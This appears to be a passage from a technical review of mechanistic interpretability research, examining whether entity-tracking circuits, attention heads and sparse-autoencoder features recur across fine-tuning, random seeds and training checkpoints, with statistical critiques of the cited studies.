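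Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 small could do IOI and Llama-7B could track entities fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that fine-tuning may have a larger effect when the model starts out poor at the task. They fine-tuned three models on arithmetic, number sequences and similar problems. Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 rose from 18% to about 80%. They used EAP-IG to find circuits at successive checkpoints and measured the average change per step as a share of the initial circuit. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, mostly in the middle layers.

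Repeated searches of an unchanged network also return different edges, and this measure does not subtract that variation. The circuit of a model that gets most answers wrong is also hard to interpret, because a faithful circuit mainly reproduces the errors. In a practical experiment, Wang, Hu and colleagues gave more trainable weights to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On number sequences, this raised accuracy to 92%, compared with 82% when they chose five layers at random. This is some independent evidence that edge changes identify layers where training helps, although a control that always picked middle layers might have done as well.

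These findings don't necessarily conflict with the work on Llama. Existing heads can stay in the circuit while their connections change, and Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test what each head does. Their results are a reason to claim that fine-tuning preserves a circuit only for tasks the original model can already do.

### Position, word and pointer

The account of Llama-7B depends on position, and later work tested whether other models rely on it too. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position is one of three mechanisms that models combine to retrieve linked words. Given a list of who loves what, the model might find what Tim loves in these ways:

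- The positional mechanism notes that Tim is in the fourth pair and fetches the thing in the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the word "Tim" and fetches the other word.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer, "tea", which it follows back to that word in the list.

The pointer is useful because a token cannot attend to later tokens. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list, so the token "Tim" cannot hold any information about tea for the model to match to the question. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea" and retrieve it from there when it processes the question.

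To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers constructed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one pair, the original prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and includes a question about Tim. The second lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and includes a question about Ann. The researchers patch the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, into the original run. Ann is second in the second list, so the positional mechanism gives "jam", the second item in the original list. The lexical mechanism looks up Ann in the original list and gives "ale". The reflexive mechanism follows the pointer to "pie".

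The patch might have copied the word "pie" itself, because "pie" is also the answer to the second prompt. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not occur in the original prompt. The patched model did not answer "cod", as expected if the patch carried a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

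Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on all nine and another eight on two of the smaller models. In lists of 20 pairs, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last pairs but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the signal was blurred and the model often picked a neighbouring pair. In the two models tested with lists of 3 to 20 pairs, the mechanism became less reliable in the middle positions as the list grew. In the Qwen family, it was stronger in larger models.

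The researchers also fitted a formula for the score of the $i$-th candidate answer:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$, while each of the other two terms adds to a single pair. The weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ depend on $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's real output (1 means identical). A purely positional prediction that picks exactly one pair scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all pairs as equally likely.

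That comparison exaggerates the failure of the positional account, because a prediction that puts all its probability on one position scores badly whenever the positional signal is imprecise. When the prediction was spread over nearby positions in a bell curve, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on whether the question asked for the first, second or third word of a group. The other mechanisms are still needed to explain the rest of the model's behaviour. The scores are for averages over 150 interventions, so they describe the model's typical behaviour better than its answer to any one prompt.

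Earlier tests may have suggested that the model relies on position because they kept it from using the alternatives. In Prakash and colleagues' position test, the second prompt has different objects and box labels, so a lexical or reflexive pointer taken from it matches nothing in the original prompt. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that these pointers referred to, the model also relied on position alone.

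An order-based signal can still contain more than one number. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the token for a place encodes both which person it belongs to and which relation it expresses, each numbered by order of mention. Shifting either number changed the answer as predicted. The questions were indirect to prevent the model from matching their wording to the text, so the result does not show how much models use these numbers when they can match words.

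### Boxes whose contents change

The Llama circuit handles boxes whose contents stay the same. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. They used the same search procedure on CodeLlama-13B and Gemma 2 2B, which were trained separately by different companies. In their prompts, the box being asked about held one object from the original list and one that an instruction had added, and they searched separately for the heads responsible for each object. For the object from the original list, the search returned the same four groups in both models. From the value fetchers back to the structure readers, the groups had 45, 26, 25 and 10 heads in CodeLlama and 13, 16, 12 and 9 in Gemma. A search for four groups at four fixed places will tend to find them, but patching confirmed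 that both models pass on positional information at the last token. This is evidence from independent training runs that the roles recur, which the fine-tuned models couldn't provide.

Different heads can also play the same role within a single model. When an instruction puts a new object into a box, CodeLlama binds the object to the box with structure readers that barely overlap with those it uses for the original list. Yet when Tang and colleagues swapped the two sets between the circuits, much of the performance remained.

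CodeLlama handles removal differently, tagging the removed object so that the model is less likely to name it, whichever box the question is about. If the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama omitted it from that box in 84% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 49%. When one instruction removed an object and another put it back, CodeLlama failed 62% of the time and the larger model only 1%. Both models therefore have the same weakness, but the larger one can often overcome it.

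Tang and colleagues found that these models gather the relevant information once the question names a box. They found no sign that the models update a full record of the boxes as they read, as some small models trained specifically to track permutations do. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports a similar result for instructions that swap the contents of two boxes. The models keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when they answer. In two Gemma and two Llama models, between 38 and 83 heads reproduced most of the performance.

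The families seem to differ in how they carry out this last step. Each box and its object share a tag, and one group of heads uses the tags to decide where to attend. If the heads match a tag in the query to a tag in the keys, changing either tag should redirect their attention, and changing both should have no net effect. Oh and Demberg tested this by shifting the tags. Positive numbers mean attention moved towards the other box.

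| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma 2 9B shows the expected pattern clearly. In the Llama models, only the keys matter much, so they appear to implement the same general strategy differently. But the evidence for a difference between families is weak, because the effects in the larger Gemma model are small and the smaller Llama model answered only 71% of the questions correctly.

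## Attention heads compared across dozens of training runs

CodeLlama and Gemma track entities with similar groups of heads, but they differ in size, data and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the random seed. Isolating it requires training one design many times and changing only the seed. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 small language models this way.

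The models come in 26 configurations. Twenty-four combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers, and with one of two training algorithms. The team trained each of these from 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text. The other two configurations use the 12-layer GPT-2 small, one with each training algorithm. The team trained these from five seeds each on 9 billion tokens.

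### Scoring the stability of a head

Head numbers are arbitrary between runs, so the score has to find a partner for each head before it can compare them. Bali and colleagues choose one run as the anchor and score each of its heads as follows:

1. They run the anchor and another network on the same prompt and record every head's attention matrix. Row $i$ of the matrix shows how token $i$ divides its attention among the tokens up to and including itself.
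2. They flatten the matrices of the anchor head and a head in the same layer of the other network into two long vectors and compute their cosine similarity. It is 1 if the two heads attend identically and 0 if they never attend to the same place. They average this over 100 prompts.
3. They repeat this for every head in that layer of the other network and keep the highest average.
4. They average these best matches over all the other runs.

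For head $i$ of anchor $m$, the result is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A^m_i(p),\,A^n_j(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is the set of prompts and $A^n_j(p)$ is the attention matrix of head $j$ in run $n$ on prompt $p$.

Because the last step is an average, heads with very different patterns of matches can get the same score. A head scores 0.70 if its best match is 0.70 in every run, but also if 40% of runs contain a perfect copy and the best match in each of the others is 0.50.

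### The dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches between heads in different layers, scores rose only slightly, and most heads' best match was still in the same layer. Middle-layer heads were more likely to have their best match in a neighbouring layer. The previous-token heads that Trott studied also formed in different layers depending on the seed, though at a predictable time.

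Some of the middle-layer heads may not have finished forming. The 8-layer models saw 2 billion tokens, about as many as Pythia had seen when its previous-token heads appeared. Token counts are an imperfect comparison, because Bali and colleagues used very small batches, which gave their models far more weight updates per token. GPT-2 small also had a wide gap after 9 billion tokens, so short training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

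The matching procedure can raise similarity scores because it allows several anchor heads to be matched to the same partner. Suppose heads a and b have similarities of 0.9 and 0.85 to head c, and 0.3 each to head d. Both are matched to c, and their average score is 0.875. With one-to-one matching, the best possible average would be 0.6. The best of 16 candidates also tends to be a closer match than the best of 8, which may be why the gap was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer.

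Middle-layer heads score low even on this lenient measure, so the evidence that they vary is fairly strong. The evidence that early and late layers are stable is weaker. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same layer of a single network, and found that those in early and late layers attend much more alike than those in the middle. If all eight heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, each will have a close match in another run even if only that shared pattern recurs. A better test would measure how much more similar a head is to its best match than to an average head in that layer.

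Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop comes from how similarity is calculated. If one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the previous token, their attention matrices match in the first two rows, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second token's predecessor is the first token. The matrices do not overlap in any other row, so their cosine similarity on a prompt of $n$ tokens is $2/n$. This falls from 0.4 at 5 tokens to 0.04 at 50, although neither head has changed what it does.

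### Similar attention and similar function

An attention matrix shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what it copies or how later layers use the result. The score could therefore match a name mover with a negative name mover, although the two have opposite effects on the answer. It can also miss a role shared by heads that attend to different tokens, such as duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which both mark the repeated name in the IOI circuit.

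A head can have a high stability score even if no circuit needs it. Heads that attend mostly to the first token match one another almost perfectly, but many of them do little. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* found that more than 12% of heads were inactive on average, and that removing them in specific contexts kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, within 1% of the original. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that heads attending to the first token play no part in copying in Pythia, and that they were rare among the heads that all their searches selected.

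Bali and colleagues tested whether stable heads matter by setting each head's output to zero and recording the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in later layers. The team concludes that unstable heads become more important with depth. The lay summary for *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* at ICML 2026 limits this claim to "some deeper layers", which is closer to the evidence.

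Even that claim is tentative, because a layer with eight heads gives only eight data points, and a correlation between eight points has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Inactive heads could also produce a negative correlation by themselves, since they are easy to match across runs and harmless to remove. The correlation would then reflect the difference between active and inactive heads, and would be little evidence of whether the most important active heads are the hardest to find again.

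### Weight decay makes heads more alike

The two training algorithms are Adam, a standard method for updating weights, and AdamW, which adds weight decay. After each ordinary update, AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \gamma\lambda\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weight before the step, $\theta'_t$ is the weight after the ordinary update, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. When $\lambda$ is zero, AdamW is the same as Adam. Bali and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

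Training with AdamW instead of Adam clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP layers and in all the attention-only models. It made little difference in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP layers. Perplexity hardly changed, so two training recipes can produce models that perform equally well but differ in how stable their heads are across runs. The comparison is cleanest for models with up to 8 layers, which had the same learning rate under both optimizers. For GPT-2 small, the AdamW runs also had twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so either change could have caused the improvement.

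The idea for this experiment came from the finding that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations between −0.03 and −0.84 across the 8-layer configurations. But a head's attention depends on the product of its query and key weights, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights wouldn't change where the head attends. AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs, as Bali and colleagues expected, but this doesn't show that smaller outputs made the heads more stable.

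Another possible explanation is that weight decay removes traces of the initial weights. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000. The smaller models trained for several hundred thousand steps, enough to reduce a weight that received no other updates to a few per cent of its initial value. Decay can't reverse outcomes that the initial weights have already influenced, such as which head specialised first, so this would explain only part of the variation between seeds.

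Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove something similar for a much simpler network, a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input by two matrices in turn and learns to reproduce it. The one-number version needs weights $w$ and $e$ with $we = 1$. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both work, and without weight decay the starting values determine which solution training finds. Weight decay penalises $w^2 + e^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second, so it favours balanced weights whatever the start. In their tests of the full autoencoder, pairs of runs without decay never learned matching geometry, however much data they had. With decay, they matched reliably with at least 4,096 training examples.

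This theorem can't directly explain Bali and colleagues' result, because scaling up a head's query weights and scaling down its key weights to compensate leaves its attention matrix unchanged. The effect was also less clear in the image networks that Shi and colleagues trained. With enough data, those networks placed the same inputs nearest to one another even without weight decay.

Ordinary language models are probably closer to the AdamW runs than to the Adam runs, since Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe a weight decay of 0.1 as the usual setting for training them. They also found that a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank (the number of independent directions a matrix uses) of a head's combined query-key matrix, but barely changed the rank of the matrix that determines what the head copies. At 0.1, both matrices were still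 close to full rank, so lower rank probably doesn't explain the gain in stability. But decay may affect where heads attend more than what they copy, and Bali and colleagues' score captures only where they attend.

### Is the residual stream more stable?

If heads differ between runs but the models predict equally well, the heads' combined output may be more consistent than the heads themselves. Bali and colleagues compared the residual stream across runs after each layer's attention, and it scored higher than the heads in that layer. The choice between Adam and AdamW made no major difference.

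However, they measured the residual stream's stability differently, with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA builds a table of how similar its internal vectors are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables. It doesn't require matching individual neurons, and rotating all of a network's vectors together doesn't change the score. CKA and cosine similarity are on different scales, so the gap between a CKA score of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 between attention matrices doesn't show how much more stable the residual stream is.

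The two measures also have different chance levels. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of unrelated random data. When both networks have vectors of $P$ numbers and there are $N$ inputs, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

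Most of Bali and colleagues' models have vectors of 512 numbers. If each of their 100 prompts contributed one vector, unrelated random data would have a CKA score of about 0.84. This estimate is rough because the formula is for linear CKA, and they used another version. Real activations also vary along fewer directions than random ones, which lowers the chance level. Shi and colleagues derive a version of the formula that uses the effective number of directions, and with 20 in each network it would put chance at about 0.20.

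A corrected version of CKA removes this bias. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared unrelated sets of random data, each with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. The ordinary score was 0.976, as the formula predicts, and the corrected score was 0.001. Seven language models from different families still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with the corrected measure. When the researchers replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average was 0.46. Even untrained networks therefore look fairly similar when they process the same text, so a high score for models trained from two seeds isn't good evidence that they learned the same thing.

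Murphy and colleagues recommend shuffling the inputs of one network as a control. The claim that the residual stream is more stable than attention heads would have better support if the residual stream exceeded its shuffled score by much more than heads exceeded a comparable baseline. One overall similarity score can't show whether particular directions in the residual stream recur across seeds.

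### Typical and unusual runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* complements this work with fifty much longer training runs, each on about 300 billion tokens. It compares the models' capabilities and weight statistics but does not identify circuits.

Models of the same size trained from different seeds usually had similar accuracy, but their individual answers varied much more. The researchers compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. The researchers suspect that all the models begin with the same wrong default answers, which probably explains the early peak.

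Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two runs compute their answers in the same way. Results may differ for larger models and other measures of agreement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared models' probabilities for the next token and found that larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

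Two of the fifty runs stood out, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both had spikes in training loss, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one task. They are presumably the two seeds in which Yao and colleagues saw the subject-verb agreement circuit grow again late in training. The two-standard-deviation rule works only if outliers are rare, because outliers also increase the standard deviation. If three of ten runs were equally bad, each would be at most about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the rule would miss them all.

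The weights of these two runs looked unusual before their accuracy fell. The researchers summarised each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs went through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state early, skipped the next and later returned to a state they had already left. Reliable predictions of final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so the method isn't yet useful as an early warning.

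A new seed in these runs changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. To separate the two effects, EleutherAI released extra runs of Pythia-160M. Three change only the initial weights, and *PolyPythias* lists another three that change only the data order. If a circuit moved when the initial weights changed but not when the data order did, that would point to the initial weights as the cause. Three runs of each kind could reveal only a large difference.

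### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in one network and then finds it in every one of $n$ further runs. If a share $p$ of all possible runs lacked it, the chance of this perfect record would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with the record at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Further runs, all with the mechanism | Largest plausible share of runs without it |
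|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The network in which a researcher first finds a mechanism can't be used to test whether the mechanism recurs in other seeds. Ten seeds of Pythia therefore provide nine tests, as many as Rivière and Trott had for Pythia 14M. Finding the mechanism in all nine would show that it is common, but more than a quarter of training runs could still lack it.

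A single run without the mechanism raises the largest plausible share of such runs from 28% to 43% in a sample of nine, and from 6% to 9% in a sample of 50. Leaving out unusual runs also raises this limit. A researcher who found a circuit in seed 0 of Pythia-410M and discarded the two outliers would have seven runs left and a limit of 35%, and the claim would apply only to runs without loss spikes.

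The outliers in *PolyPythias* don't establish that training becomes less reliable as models grow. None of the ten runs of Pythia-160M was an outlier, but by the same calculation, up to 26% of such runs could be, which is more than the 20% observed at 410 million parameters.

Fifty runs make 1,225 pairs, but those pairs aren't independent, because each run appears in 49 of them. Only 25 pairs can be formed without reusing a run, and even if all 25 agreed, up to 11% of pairs across all possible runs could still disagree. Shi and colleagues avoid the overlap by using each run in only one pair, and they call agreement reliable only if they can be 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs agree. Meeting that standard takes at least 29 pairs, even if all of them agree.

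The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One carefully tested exception refutes the claim that every run contains a mechanism, and five successes out of five support the claim that most runs do. Claiming that at least nine in ten do requires 29 successes without a failure. Small studies can also miss rare alternatives. If a tenth of runs used a different algorithm, a study of five runs would have a 59% chance of including none of them.

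All these figures assume that the runs are independent and that the test for the mechanism is always correct. A test that accepts the best available head in any network would report the mechanism in every run, even if it didn't recur. Bali and colleagues' scores from fifty runs therefore don't establish a 6% upper limit on the share of runs that lack a circuit. To get such a limit, a researcher would have to define a role, choose a threshold in advance and count the runs in which a head passes a causal test for that role. The limit would apply only to the model size, data and training recipe tested, and running more seeds of a small model wouldn't extend it to a larger one.

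## Learned features compared across random seeds

An attention head is at least a ready-made part, so Bali and colleagues could look for its counterpart in another run. Many recent circuits instead connect features that researchers first have to extract from the network, as Li and Subramani did in Gemma 2 2B. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few reusable directions:

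$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. A feature's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction it reads from $h$, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat{h}$ and $h$.

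An edge between two features in a circuit can recur across seeds only if both features recur. If 42% of the features in each of two layers recur, and do so independently, only about 18% of the possible edges between those layers can recur.

The learned features depend on two random seeds, the network's and the autoencoder's. Retraining only the autoencoder with a new seed shows how much the features vary when the network stays the same. Retraining the network as well adds any variation caused by differences between the networks.

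### Retraining the autoencoder on one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Because features have no natural order, the researchers paired them one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features met this standard.

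In Llama 3 8B, autoencoders trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their features, but they had 131,000 features each, so the drop may not be due to the larger language model. On Pythia-160M, the overlap fell with a larger dictionary (the autoencoder's set of features) or more features active at once, and rose with longer training.

With nine autoencoders, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some features must recur far more reliably than others.

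In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of individual features across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders contain a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% do. Most features were near one of these extremes. The proportions of stable and unstable features depended on the type of autoencoder. ReLU autoencoders are trained with a penalty on total feature strength, TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature.

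| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. Part of the ReLU autoencoders' stability comes with poorer reconstruction. But the ReLU autoencoder with 91 active features per token reconstructs about as well as the TopK autoencoder with 32 and is still more stable, although it uses nearly three times as many features. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU autoencoders overlapped more across seeds, which helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders reported that over 90% of features recurred.

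The unstable features matter less to the network. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mostly concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable features more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. A circuit made of the features with the largest effects may therefore be more repeatable than expected from the overall percentages.

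Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different autoencoders span largely the same region of activation space. Two autoencoders can cover the same region with different directions, which would explain the instability. The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders nearly always recovered the 80, but a direction learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2.

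More training did not remove the problem, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Good reconstruction does not guarantee the same features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A TopK-style autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved most of the model's behaviour, but only 2% of its features matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. These figures might be lower for autoencoders with different seeds, because the ones compared seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper gives as examples, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

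A feature can also have an accurate description without being stable across seeds. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high description scores even from a GPT-2 with random weights, where few features were stable. They suggest pooling features from several autoencoders and keeping those that recur most. After brief further training, the pooled dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Researchers could then look for circuits among its features.

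### A rotation between separately trained networks

Retraining the network also makes features harder to compare. Every component reads the residual stream through a weight matrix, so rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the computation unchanged, apart from complications with normalisation. There is therefore no reason to expect the same feature to have the same direction in two runs, or the same head to have the same number.

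*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares learned features across nine seeds of Pythia-70M and across runs of a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match. McCann trained an autoencoder on each run and looked for similar decoder directions between runs. In the small model's later layers, at least 98% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the share was similar in Pythia's middle layers. By this measure, the runs had learned nearly the same features.

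McCann then applied one run's autoencoder to another run's activations. The explained variance was negative in all the interior layers of the small model and in Pythia's later layers, so the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation.

To correct for a difference in orientation, McCann used a Procrustes fit. Both networks process the same text, and each gives a table of activations with one row per token. After subtracting the averages, the fit finds the orthogonal matrix that brings the second table closest to the first:

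$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\; \lVert A_2\,O - A_1 \rVert_F$$

An orthogonal matrix can only rotate or reflect the activations, so it preserves distances and angles. If one network represents two tokens as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a quarter turn makes them match. In general, the solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_2^\top A_1$. One batch of text is enough to compute $R$.

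After this rotation, the borrowed autoencoder's explained variance rose to 0.976–0.990 in the small model and 0.85–0.99 in Pythia-70M. The fitted rotations looked like random ones. In Pythia's 512 dimensions, their average distance from the identity matrix (no rotation) was 31.99, compared with 32.00 expected for a random rotation.

The rotation restores reconstruction better than it restores individual features. In Pythia, it raised the correlation between a feature's activity in two runs from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. In the small model, the autoencoder reconstructed random noise almost as well as real activations when the noise had the same mean and covariance, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 for the noise. A rotation that only lined up the main directions of variation could therefore restore most of the reconstruction score without matching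 the features.

The 98% figure is harder to reconcile with the other results. If the two networks' directions differ by a random rotation, a feature's best match among the roughly 4,000 in the other Pythia autoencoder should have a cosine similarity below 0.2. McCann found averages above 0.9 without applying any rotation. The most likely explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders stayed close to them, although McCann doesn't report their seeds. The matches would then reflect those weights rather than what the networks had learned. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier study that matched features between layers of Gemma 2, because all the autoencoders it used had the same seed.

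McCann's abstract also claims that the fit transfers steering vectors, which are directions that an experimenter adds to activations to change a model's behaviour. But the experiments applied the vectors without rotating them, and in Pythia the vectors had the wrong effects. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, lists an improvement from rotating them as a prediction. McCann has not tested models with 10 billion parameters or more, and says that a pair in which rotation fails to improve reconstruction would refute the account. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that, in two small designs, one rotation brings the overall shape of two runs' activations into close agreement.

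### Neurons that recur

The rotation problem does not affect neurons in an MLP layer, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This fixes the neurons' directions, although their order is still arbitrary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) could therefore compare neurons directly, without training an autoencoder. They computed the correlation between every pair of neurons in five GPT-2 models with different seeds, using 100 million tokens, and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across models.

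Most of these universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some switched off attention heads, and others made the model more or less certain of its next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training in five other models. More than 80% of those universal at one checkpoint were still universal at later ones, and removing them significantly increased the loss. Networks could still share many features despite the low overall share of universal neurons, because each network can spread the same feature over a different combination of neurons.

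### Features over the course of training

McCann's rotation helps less between checkpoints. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70M training run. An autoencoder trained on one checkpoint scored −0.86 on the other, and 0.73 after a fitted rotation. McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work because it covers only one pair of checkpoints and one layer.

A crosscoder avoids having to match separate dictionaries. It is an autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, with one list of features but separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on three models with about 1 billion parameters each. For each feature $i$, they estimated the effect $\text{IE}_i^c$ of removing it at checkpoint $c$ on subject-verb agreement, and calculated that checkpoint's share of the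 total:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

In Pythia 1B, a feature for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered almost only at the last of these checkpoints. Early features tended to respond to particular tokens and later ones to grammatical categories. Accuracy had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but important features kept appearing. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in the attention heads that handle agreement.

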